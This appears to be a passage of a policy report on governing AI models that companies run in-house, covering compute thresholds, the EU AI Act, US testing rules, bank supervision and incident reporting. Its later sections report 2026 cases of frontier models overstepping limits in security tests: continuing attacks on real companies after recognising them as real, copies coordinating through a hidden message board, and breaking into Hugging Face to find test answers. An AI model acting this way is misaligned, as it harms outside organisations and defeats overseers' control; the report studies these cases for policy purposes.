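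The remaining option is to track chip sales. Nvidia and its distributors know who first bought each chip. Epoch AI's public database of AI chip sales, built from financial reports and company disclosures, gives only totals, but a government could ask the sellers to identify individual buyers. Sales records would show who has enough hardware to pretrain a large model. They would miss smuggled chips, and they become less reliable each time somebody resells one. They also can't show what a buyer does with the chips. A hospital that bought 64 H100s to read scans could use them to post-train a language model without buying anything new.

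The scarcity of the largest clusters also helps compute rules work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, even though Huawei makes its own chips and has Chinese state support. An ordinary company would find it even harder to assemble a frontier cluster unnoticed. Small clusters, however, are plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

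Regulators mostly have to rely on what developers tell them about their compute use, whether the chips are in a cloud or on the developer's own premises. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the authorities in the EU, the US and the UK all use figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. The European Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25, and so stay outside the rules for systemic risk.

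*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, one of which would lower the thresholds about far enough to cover ordinary post-training. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP and for anything with more computing power than 16 H100s. Under such an agreement, Moonshot could not legally have trained Kimi K2, and the company with 64 chips would have to be licensed or monitored. The other three proposals that give numbers start at 10^25 FLOP.

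The strict version would be an extremely inefficient way to oversee in-house AI, because inspectors would have to visit a great many universities, hospitals and insurance companies to find the few organisations doing anything dangerous. A regulator could do more by examining Moonshot's next model before Moonshot publishes it, since thousands of organisations will start from its weights once they are published. The strict version might still be worthwhile to someone who believes the world must stop AI development altogether.

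## Who answers for a model that a company runs itself?

Compute thresholds mostly miss a company that post-trains a model on 64 chips, but other laws still apply to it. A bank, for example, can lose its licence, and its supervisor can demand its records. This is the best argument that in-house AI contains risk rather than spreading it.

A company that runs a model itself is accountable, but mostly for unfair decisions, lost money and systems that stop working. When a company only uses a model, hardly any rules require it to look for frontier risk or to tell anyone if its own copy does something dangerous.

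### The case for a responsible owner

Providers often can't identify the people who misuse their models, let alone punish them. The person who used 29 Claude accounts to write fake political news lost only those accounts, as far as anyone knows. A bank that runs its own model, by contrast, has a registered address, named directors and assets that a court can seize. British regulators can also fine the senior manager responsible for a failure or ban that manager from the industry.

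Blame is easier to assign when a bank runs its own model. If a hosted model gives a disastrous answer, the bank can blame the provider, and the provider can blame the way the bank used it. An investigator may also be able to rerun the exact version of a self-hosted model that caused an accident, whereas a provider may have changed or withdrawn a hosted one. If the bank has post-trained its model, the same defences protect the new weights and its customers' accounts.

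But most of this argument applies to banks however they get their AI. A bank that buys from OpenAI has the same address, directors and licence as one that runs its own model. Moving in-house makes responsibility clearer and provides better evidence, but the bank loses the provider's monitoring.

The argument is also much weaker for companies that don't need a regulator's permission to trade, such as furniture makers and many of the software start-ups that do most of the post-training. No inspector is likely to ask about their language models.

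A company that runs its own model can be sued, but lawsuits are a poor defence against very large harm. A company worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, whether its AI agent causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion. An EU directive that member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for injuries caused by faulty software. But it covers only products on the market, so someone harmed by a model that a company runs just for its own staff would usually have to prove negligence.

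### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility among the company that develops a model, companies that change it and companies that use it. The developer counts as a "provider" even if it publishes the weights and never hosts the model.

Suppose a Dutch bank downloads a model from Moonshot. Moonshot must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as the European Commission explains. If the model poses systemic risk, Moonshot must also notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

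The Act excuses open-weight developers from the documentation only if the model's licence is genuinely open and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires larger sellers to negotiate a separate agreement.

A bank that post-trains the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which usually means passing the one-third threshold. Even then, it generally has to document only its own changes, but the heavier safety duties apply if the modified model poses systemic risk.

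If a bank only uses the model, its duties under the EU AI Act depend on what the model is used for. The bank has almost none if the model drafts internal emails. Deciding who gets a loan is a high-risk use, so the bank must ensure human oversight and keep logs for at least six months, although the EU has postponed these rules.

A bank that builds its own loan system takes on more duties than one that buys it. The bank counts as the system's provider, so it must assess the system's risks, test it and document it, which the seller would otherwise do. The bank's financial supervisor will enforce these rules, so the bank would be more accountable for this use after leaving its supplier.

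The list of high-risk uses is a poor guide to which models have dangerous abilities. A company could use the same model to assess loans in one department and draft emails in another. An employee in either department could ask it for help with a cyberattack, but only the loan department would have the extra duties that come with a high-risk use.

### Models that never leave the building

The AI Act normally applies to a model once somebody puts it on the EU market. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, deals with a company that integrates its own model into a system for its own use. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law.

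According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the company is exempt from a developer's duties only if the model serves purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, does not affect people's rights, and does not pose systemic risk.

If a bank pretrained a general-purpose model and used it only to search its technical manuals, the bank would probably be exempt. It would lose the exemption if the model approved loans, because lending is a service the bank sells. It would also lose the exemption if the model screened job applicants, because that affects the applicants' rights. If the model posed systemic risk, the bank would not be exempt even if it only used the model to search manuals, because such models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

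This exemption is narrow and matters to few companies. It covers a company's own model, and a bank that runs Moonshot's weights unchanged has no developer's duties anyway. But a company that trains its own model judges for itself whether it meets the conditions. If the model is just below the systemic-risk threshold and the company decides that the exemption applies, it doesn't have to tell anyone that the model exists.

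Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that the Act also covers leading developers' internal use of unreleased models. The developers build these models into systems with real permissions, which counts as putting them on the market under Recital 97. Apollo Research acknowledges one exception, for models and systems that a company trains and uses solely for scientific research and development.

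The argument is persuasive for an agent that maintains a developer's live software but less so for one that only runs experiments, and companies will be tempted to describe as much as they can as research. Outside the AI industry, a drug company that trained a biology model purely for its own research could use the exception to argue that the Act doesn't apply, even though this is one of the few in-house models that might raise a serious biological risk.

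### The American testing framework

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has had a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The scheme could help a company that runs its own model, but only if somebody has tested the weights the company downloads.

On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to create the scheme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and their developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order did not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, and it explicitly imposed no licensing requirement.

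Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic's best models offline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the shutdown made the scheme voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

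Even if they are right, this kind of pressure works best on a company that hosts its models, because nobody can recall published weights. American export rules also generally don't cover material that is already public. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models.

The administration at first decided the opposite, telling leading AI companies on 4 August that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but did not clearly define those last two terms. The framework would not restrict open-weight models after developers released them.

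The exemption mainly concerned American developers. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on developers' cooperation. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so including the American ones would still have left a large gap.

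The exemption still had plausible reasons. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) points out that open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones. The administration also didn't want regulation to help China win the technology race. But some open-weight developers were unhappy about being left out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports fears that customers would prefer closed models because they looked "government-approved".

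At the same 4 August meeting, officials told companies they might add open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a Wired report that the White House was preparing to include those that reached frontier-level abilities. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, noted that the gap had begun to matter to banks choosing between AI vendors. By the end of the month, the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*, which would affect companies that self-host far more than any test would.

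It is still unclear whether the change happened, because the framework is secret. In September the White House's cyber office agreed to produce documents for a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. At the end of October it withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). The White House also launched the Super Intelligence Force that month, a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's head may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself.

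A bank that downloads an American open-weight model therefore can't check whether the government has tested it unless the developer chooses to say so. Even a tested model may have passed only a hacking test, because that's all the order called for.

The scheme also does little when an organisation pretrains a model for its own staff. The 30-day period comes before a planned release, and this organisation isn't planning one. Nolan describes internal use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals. The framework reportedly limits how a developer's own employees can use a model while the government examines it, but that helps only if the developer has submitted the model.

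### California asks about internal use

California's SB 53 covers internal use, but only for developers of the very largest models. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that the definition of a catastrophe includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

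The public can't read these summaries. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement to publish the risk assessments for internal models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough that it must submit the summaries.

California's SB 53 is still unusual in requiring a developer to send a government a summary of the risks from a model it has never released. A bank that post-trains Kimi K3 does not have to send one, because its training run is thousands of times too small for the requirement to apply.

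### What a bank's supervisors can see

Banks are a good test of the argument for accountable owners because few companies face closer supervision. Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and their supervisors have learned to distrust those models.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator set the pattern with guidance for banks. They told banks to keep a list of their models, document how each one worked, have it checked by people who had not built it, and keep checking it while it was in use. Banks had to do this for purchased models too, although the regulators recognised that sellers might keep some details secret.

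The guidance described a model as something that turns data into *quantitative* estimates. This clearly covers a credit score but not a chatbot that drafts letters. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, used a broader definition in rules that took effect in 2024. The rules cover models whose output is not a number, and they require a senior manager to take overall responsibility for the bank's models.

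The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, focuses more on technology failures. Banks must secure their own systems, report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For important services, the contract must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the arrangement.

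European authorities can also oversee a supplier directly if many financial companies depend on it. Their first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Suppose an EU bank replaces a hosted model with a downloaded one on its own machines.

| Who is looking | While the bank buys a hosted model | After the bank moves in-house |
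|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor, checking the model | The bank's own tests and whatever the provider discloses | The exact version, its settings and any post-training, but usually not the original training data |
| Bank supervisor, checking security and outages | The contract, the exit plan and the bank's incident reports | The bank's own machines, logs and incident reports |
| EU overseers of critical suppliers | The supplier, if they have put it on their list | Nothing, unless the bank rents machines from a listed supplier |
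| The AI provider | The bank's requests, as far as the contract allows | Nothing |

Banking supervisors gain the most when a bank runs its own model. They can ask the bank to run any test they like on it, whereas OpenAI might refuse to allow such tests on a model it hosts. The gain is limited because the bank didn't pretrain the model and may know little more than its supervisor about what went into it.

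The authorities that oversee technology suppliers lose track of a model when banks run it themselves, which could matter if many banks choose the same one. If 40 banks buy from one provider, their contract registers show that they all depend on it, but if they download Kimi K3 instead, there may be no supply contract to register. A hidden fault in Kimi K3 could then affect all 40 at once, and no one would notice the shared dependence until each supervisor asked its own banks which model they use.

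### Do these rules look for frontier risk?

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model could lose the bank money, treat customers unfairly or stop working. A team checking a loan model will test whether it predicts defaults, but not whether it can explain how to culture a virus. The team would probably not know enough biology to understand the explanation.

Some ordinary checks would still help. A list of models shows where the powerful ones are, and access controls limit which employees can reach them. DORA also requires the most important banks to have testers attack their live systems at least every three years, and these testers might find a way to hijack an AI agent. These checks help most against theft and accidents, where the bank's interests largely match the public's.

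These rules do much less about an employee who uses the model to plan a crime elsewhere. In that case, the model works as intended, no customer loses money, and the bank's systems stay up. Once the bank has left its provider, a supervisor could ask what replaced the provider's classifiers, but neither DORA nor the older model rules specifically require the supervisor to ask.

Hospitals, power companies and airlines have their own safety regulators, which likewise concentrate on the harm their industry is known for. An electricity regulator would care a lot about an AI agent that could black out a region, so it might be very good at catching that kind of frontier risk. But it would have little reason to check a power company's chatbot for information about nerve agents.

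A compute threshold doesn't solve this, because post-training can change what a model does with little computation. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using a threshold only to decide which models to examine first, and also testing for dangerous abilities and checking for important changes after the original training. No bank supervisor routinely does this work for models that banks have downloaded.

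### Who would find out?

Most of what the public knows about AI agents breaking into real systems comes from developers that chose to publish it. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Meta became the third major AI developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A bank or retailer running its own model would have less reason to disclose such a breach, since it has no reputation as an AI developer to protect and might lose customers.

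Whether a company must report an incident depends on who the company is and what kind of harm results. Frontier model developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Members of the public can report one too, as CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, notes in its digest. But the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured.

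DORA requires much faster reporting. A bank must send its first report within four hours of deciding that an incident is major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as how many customers it affected, how long it lasted and how much it cost. If a bank's agent quietly attacked another company without affecting the bank's own services, the bank might not have to report it.

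The table applies these rules to three failures. It leaves out general criminal law and data-protection law, which sometimes require a report whether or not AI was involved.

| Failure | EU bank running a downloaded model | Unlicensed company running a downloaded model | Californian frontier developer using its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee gets help with a weapon | No specific duty to report | No specific duty to report | Must report if it leads to a catastrophe |
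| An agent breaks into another company | Must report if the bank's own services suffer enough | No specific duty to report | Must report if loss of control injures someone or leads to a catastrophe |
| An agent copies itself to an outside server | Must report if the bank's own services suffer enough | No specific duty to report | Must report if someone is injured, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe |

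The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the Commission. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere. This suits a model that its developer hosts, because the developer can usually see what happened. Moonshot has the same duty for any model that the Commission classes as posing systemic risk, but it can't see what a copy run by a furniture maker is doing, and the furniture maker generally doesn't have to tell it.

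Using a hosted model wouldn't guarantee that the authorities found out either. OpenAI closed the account of the teenager in British Columbia but did not call the police. Even so, somebody outside the customer's organisation had at least seen the danger, and investigators could later ask what OpenAI knew.

American officials have started to ask more of AI developers. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force has told AI companies to report incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of the AI law research group LawAI thinks voluntary reports are not enough. He wants mandatory reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. Rules written only for AI developers would still not cover companies that run models themselves, such as the furniture maker.

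If a self-hosted agent attacked other companies, its victims would probably be the first to notice. If the furniture maker's agent broke into a timber supplier, the supplier's security staff might trace the attack to the furniture maker's network and call the police. Both the staff and the police would have little reason to suspect that a language model had acted on its own, and the evidence would be in logs that the furniture maker controls, if it kept any.

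## Is it safer to have a few powerful developers or many?

The models that broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, four of the best-known developers. Leaving powerful AI to a few developers that regulators know by name would therefore not rule out break-ins. It still seems to have an advantage, because a furniture maker whose AI agent broke into another company might never find out, let alone tell anyone.

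A handful of competing frontier developers is probably safer than dozens, and may also be safer than one. In-house AI barely changes the number of frontier developers, because very few of the organisations that run or post-train a model could build a frontier model. It could still make the world less dependent on a few companies, though most in-house users depend on a few other companies instead.

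### The case for a few

The argument for keeping the number small has four premises:

1. Every developer that can build a dangerous model has some chance of causing a disaster with it.
2. The developers' mistakes are at least partly independent of one another.
3. A single disaster could be so bad that nobody could put it right afterwards.
4. Having fewer rivals doesn't make the remaining developers much more dangerous.

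If all four claims are true, each extra developer makes a disaster more likely. People who prefer many developers mostly reject the claim about rivals, because they worry about what a company with no rivals might do.

The danger grows with the number of developers, even if they all mean well, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

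When anyone in a group can act for everybody, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. The group will therefore act too often, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the action is really harmful and each person has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

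1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and people's estimates of it have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be positive and acting. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well. If ten developers each have a model that could help someone make a virus, nine may keep theirs private while the tenth publishes its weights because it thinks vaccine researchers need them. Anyone can then download the model, and no one can undo the release.

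Downloading a model fits this problem much less well, because Moonshot had already made the choice for everybody by publishing Kimi K3 before any bank ran it. An organisation would add to the problem if it pretrained a dangerous model of its own, or if its post-training gave a model a dangerous skill that no published model had.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone share what they know, follow a law or a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated value of acting is above zero, but someone who knows that three others could also act should wait for an estimate of at least 1.

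These remedies are easier to use when there are only a few developers. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a letter from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies that asked the US government to help find a way to slow development. Getting 50 companies to endorse it would have been much harder. An organisation that trains a model in private also can't easily tell how many others have a similar one, so it doesn't know how cautious to be.

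The opposite of the unilateralist's curse occurs when an action needs everyone's consent, because one pessimist can then block it, as a single permanent member can on the United Nations Security Council. Some people who acted alone also did good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends such people more strongly. This defense has some force for AI, because Hugging Face relied on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, and a cautious committee of developers might never have let Z.ai publish the model.

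### What a race does to safety

Developers also affect one another's behaviour. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

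The model also includes enmity, *e*. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. If it is 1, a rival's success seems as bad to the team as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of a disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

as long as *μ* is smaller than *e* × *n*, and zero otherwise. More teams therefore mean less safety.

The table uses the model's formulas with enmity set to 0.5. When *μ* is 1, a team that abandons every precaution gains an advantage equal to the full difference in ability between the least and most able teams. When *μ* is 5, the advantage is a fifth of that difference.

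| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

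AI developers can see one another's benchmark results, so the bottom row is the closest to real life. In that row, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the runner-up, and the gap tends to shrink as more teams join. The percentages come from invented settings, so they aren't forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, since a developer three months ahead can't spend six months on extra safety tests without losing its lead.

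The model assumes that every team's ability comes from the same range, which is untrue of in-house developers. A hundred banks could start post-training models without affecting how fast OpenAI thinks it must move, because none of them could become the runner-up, as Moonshot could. In-house AI therefore makes the race more dangerous only if it helps companies like Moonshot catch up, but self-hosting earns them little money.

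### Counting developers

The simplest argument against having many developers is that each one adds another chance of disaster. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 9.6% with five developers and 64% with 50. This calculation uses the same formula as the unilateralist's curse. The 2% is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true chance.

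The jump from 9.6% to 64% is a strong case against in-house AI only if a company that post-trains a model on legal drafts poses the same risk as OpenAI. The next table shows the results under different assumptions about the 50 developers.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| All 50 have an independent 2% risk | 64% |
| Five have a 2% risk, and the other 45 have a 0.01% risk | 10% |
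| Each has a 1% risk of its own, and a flaw in a shared base model adds a 1% risk for all | 40% |
| A flaw in the shared base model is the only risk, at 2% | 2%, but all 50 fail together |

If the 45 extra developers are far from the frontier, they add less than half a percentage point to the risk from the leading five. That assumption will become less reliable as downloadable models improve. If each of the 45 had a 0.1% risk instead, the combined risk from all 50 would be nearly 14%.

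The rows about a shared flaw are harder to judge. Sharing a base model makes a year without any failures much more likely, but the average stays at about one failure a year, because the rare bad year has 50 of them. If one failure could start a pandemic, 50 developers with the same flaw are safer than 50 with different ones. But if each failure shuts down a hospital's computers, it is much better for the failures to happen one at a time, so that other hospitals can take the patients.

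The arithmetic is also based on the number of developers, though much of the danger comes from use. Suppose 50 hospitals together give AI agents a billion tasks a year, and each task has a one-in-ten-billion chance of starting a disaster. The yearly risk is about 10%, whether five providers run the models or the hospitals do. That risk changes only if the hospitals oversee the work better or worse than the providers would.

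### When everyone relies on the same system

People who favour many developers argue that when everyone depends on the same few companies, one mistake can harm everyone at once. They also argue that a company with unique abilities could use them against everyone else. They conclude that rivals and independent users protect the public, even if some of them make mistakes.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that relying on one system can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it. They considered employers who rank job applicants using either their own judgement or a shared algorithm. Each employer alone may do better with the algorithm, yet the employers together can end up hiring worse people. If the algorithm underrates a good applicant, every employer turns that person down, whereas employers judging separately might not all make the same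 mistake.

The loss from monoculture may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture (2026)* calculated a limit on it for one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

For in-house AI, it matters more whether organisations with separate copies of a model still make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems that share parts tend to fail the same people. Systems with the same training data reliably did, but results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, depending on how the developer had adapted it. So 40 banks that run Kimi K3 unchanged probably share nearly all its faults, while 40 that train it on different records may share fewer.

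All of this research concerns unfair or mistaken decisions about individuals, which are far from frontier risk. The closest equivalent among frontier risks would be a hidden instruction that hijacks every agent built on Kimi K3. Separate copies offer some protection against a faulty update, because organisations will install it on different days and the first victims can warn the rest. A provider that releases a faulty update could affect all its customers within hours, though it could also fix the problem for all of them just as quickly.

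### Four developers and one open door

Rival developers can share a weakness even if their models are different. In 2026 several of them hired Irregular, the security company that also tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, to measure how well their models could hack. The models had to break into a practice computer and find hidden text. The developers switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

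Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests, so these developers' risks were not independent. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake left the connection open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also named a fictional target company without realising that a real website had the same name.

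Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes AI models attacking real systems during tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four attempts, it recognised that the company was real and carried on, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

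Anthropic first blamed these incidents mainly on the faulty setup, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. Mythos 5 had seen strong evidence that the internet was real and had interpreted that evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model may have stopped only by luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the situation. None of Anthropic's tests before release had revealed misbehaviour this serious.

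Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google says Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

OpenAI's case was more serious because nobody had left a connection open. Its model found its own way to the internet through a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. Many copies of it were working on separate hacking problems, and they turned a shared software store into a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up the work.

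The copies then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems the copies discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the copies already had an answer that the test would have accepted, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

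These incidents are the best evidence that central developers are a source of frontier risk. These developers have the strongest models, often months before anyone else, and their work includes running those models without the usual safeguards. Government testers take similar risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

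The danger came from developing and testing frontier models. The same few companies would do that whether a bank bought from OpenAI or ran Kimi K3, so the bank's choice could not have prevented any of this.

### Who noticed, and who told the public

The developers' record of detecting these break-ins is poor, and their record of disclosing them is mixed.

| Break-in | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer announced it |
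|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Claude, three incidents | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic, searching old test records in July | 30 July |
| Claude, a fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in a further search in August | 9 September |
| Gemini at three companies | May 2026 | Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July | 18 September |

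Meta is missing from the table because it gave so few details when it announced its incident on 5 August. Huo (2026) called its statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, though a Meta spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a full account later.

OpenAI missed an early chance to stop its models. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand what had been happening. They incidentally cleared the message board when they rebuilt the software store, but the models soon built another board after the tests resumed.

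Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious activity. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reported the attack to the police, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents within two days but had missed some relevant records, so the fourth was not discovered until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims. Neither had noticed anything, and they might never have known about the incidents without Anthropic's search.

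Google had known about its incidents since July but announced them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the newspaper's report. Google's reason for not announcing them earlier was that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped by itself. The three companies might reasonably have wanted the public to know anyway.

An in-house developer would probably have done worse than OpenAI and Anthropic, though perhaps no worse than Google. It would rarely have a team looking for such behaviour, and it might not keep the records. However, a small organisation would have fewer records to search, and if it had kept the logs of 50,000 tasks, it could have another model read them all. It would still need a reason to look, and Anthropic looked only because a competitor had just made an embarrassing announcement.

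Hugging Face did tell the public within days, but it was the victim. A company has much less to lose by reporting a break-in than by admitting that its own agent committed one.

Even a well-prepared victim may be unable to tell who attacked it. The public learned whose models had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had records to compare with the victim's account and chose to announce what it found. If the agents had belonged to an in-house developer that kept quiet, the public might still not know who was responsible.

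In-house developers would also have fewer such incidents to disclose, because most of them never ask a model to hack anything. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and a company that uses AI to summarise contracts has little reason to worry about it. A security firm that runs hacking exercises on its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro has more reason to worry. That model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the firm could repeat Irregular's mistake with a model about as capable. Anthropic's new monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour as it happens, but the firm would have to find or build its own.

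Having one contractor run so many tests had one benefit. When Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, it fixed the fault for every developer that used it. Fifty organisations running their own tests would each have had to hear about the mistake and correct it. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for such tests and a duty to disclose what goes wrong. Rules like these would be much easier to enforce on a few large developers than on every company with a copy of Kimi.

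### What the leading developers keep to themselves

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was more capable than anything OpenAI was selling, and the public learned about it only because it escaped from a test. The unreleased model in Anthropic's report was about as capable as Mythos 5. Leading developers can use such models in their own research for months before customers can buy anything similar.

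That gap is the basis of the argument about power. A developer with a large enough private lead could use it to influence an election, outmanoeuvre its competitors or help a government spy on its critics. At the extreme, such a lead could help someone seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could replace them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them could remove that check because an AI system may do whatever its controller trained it to do.

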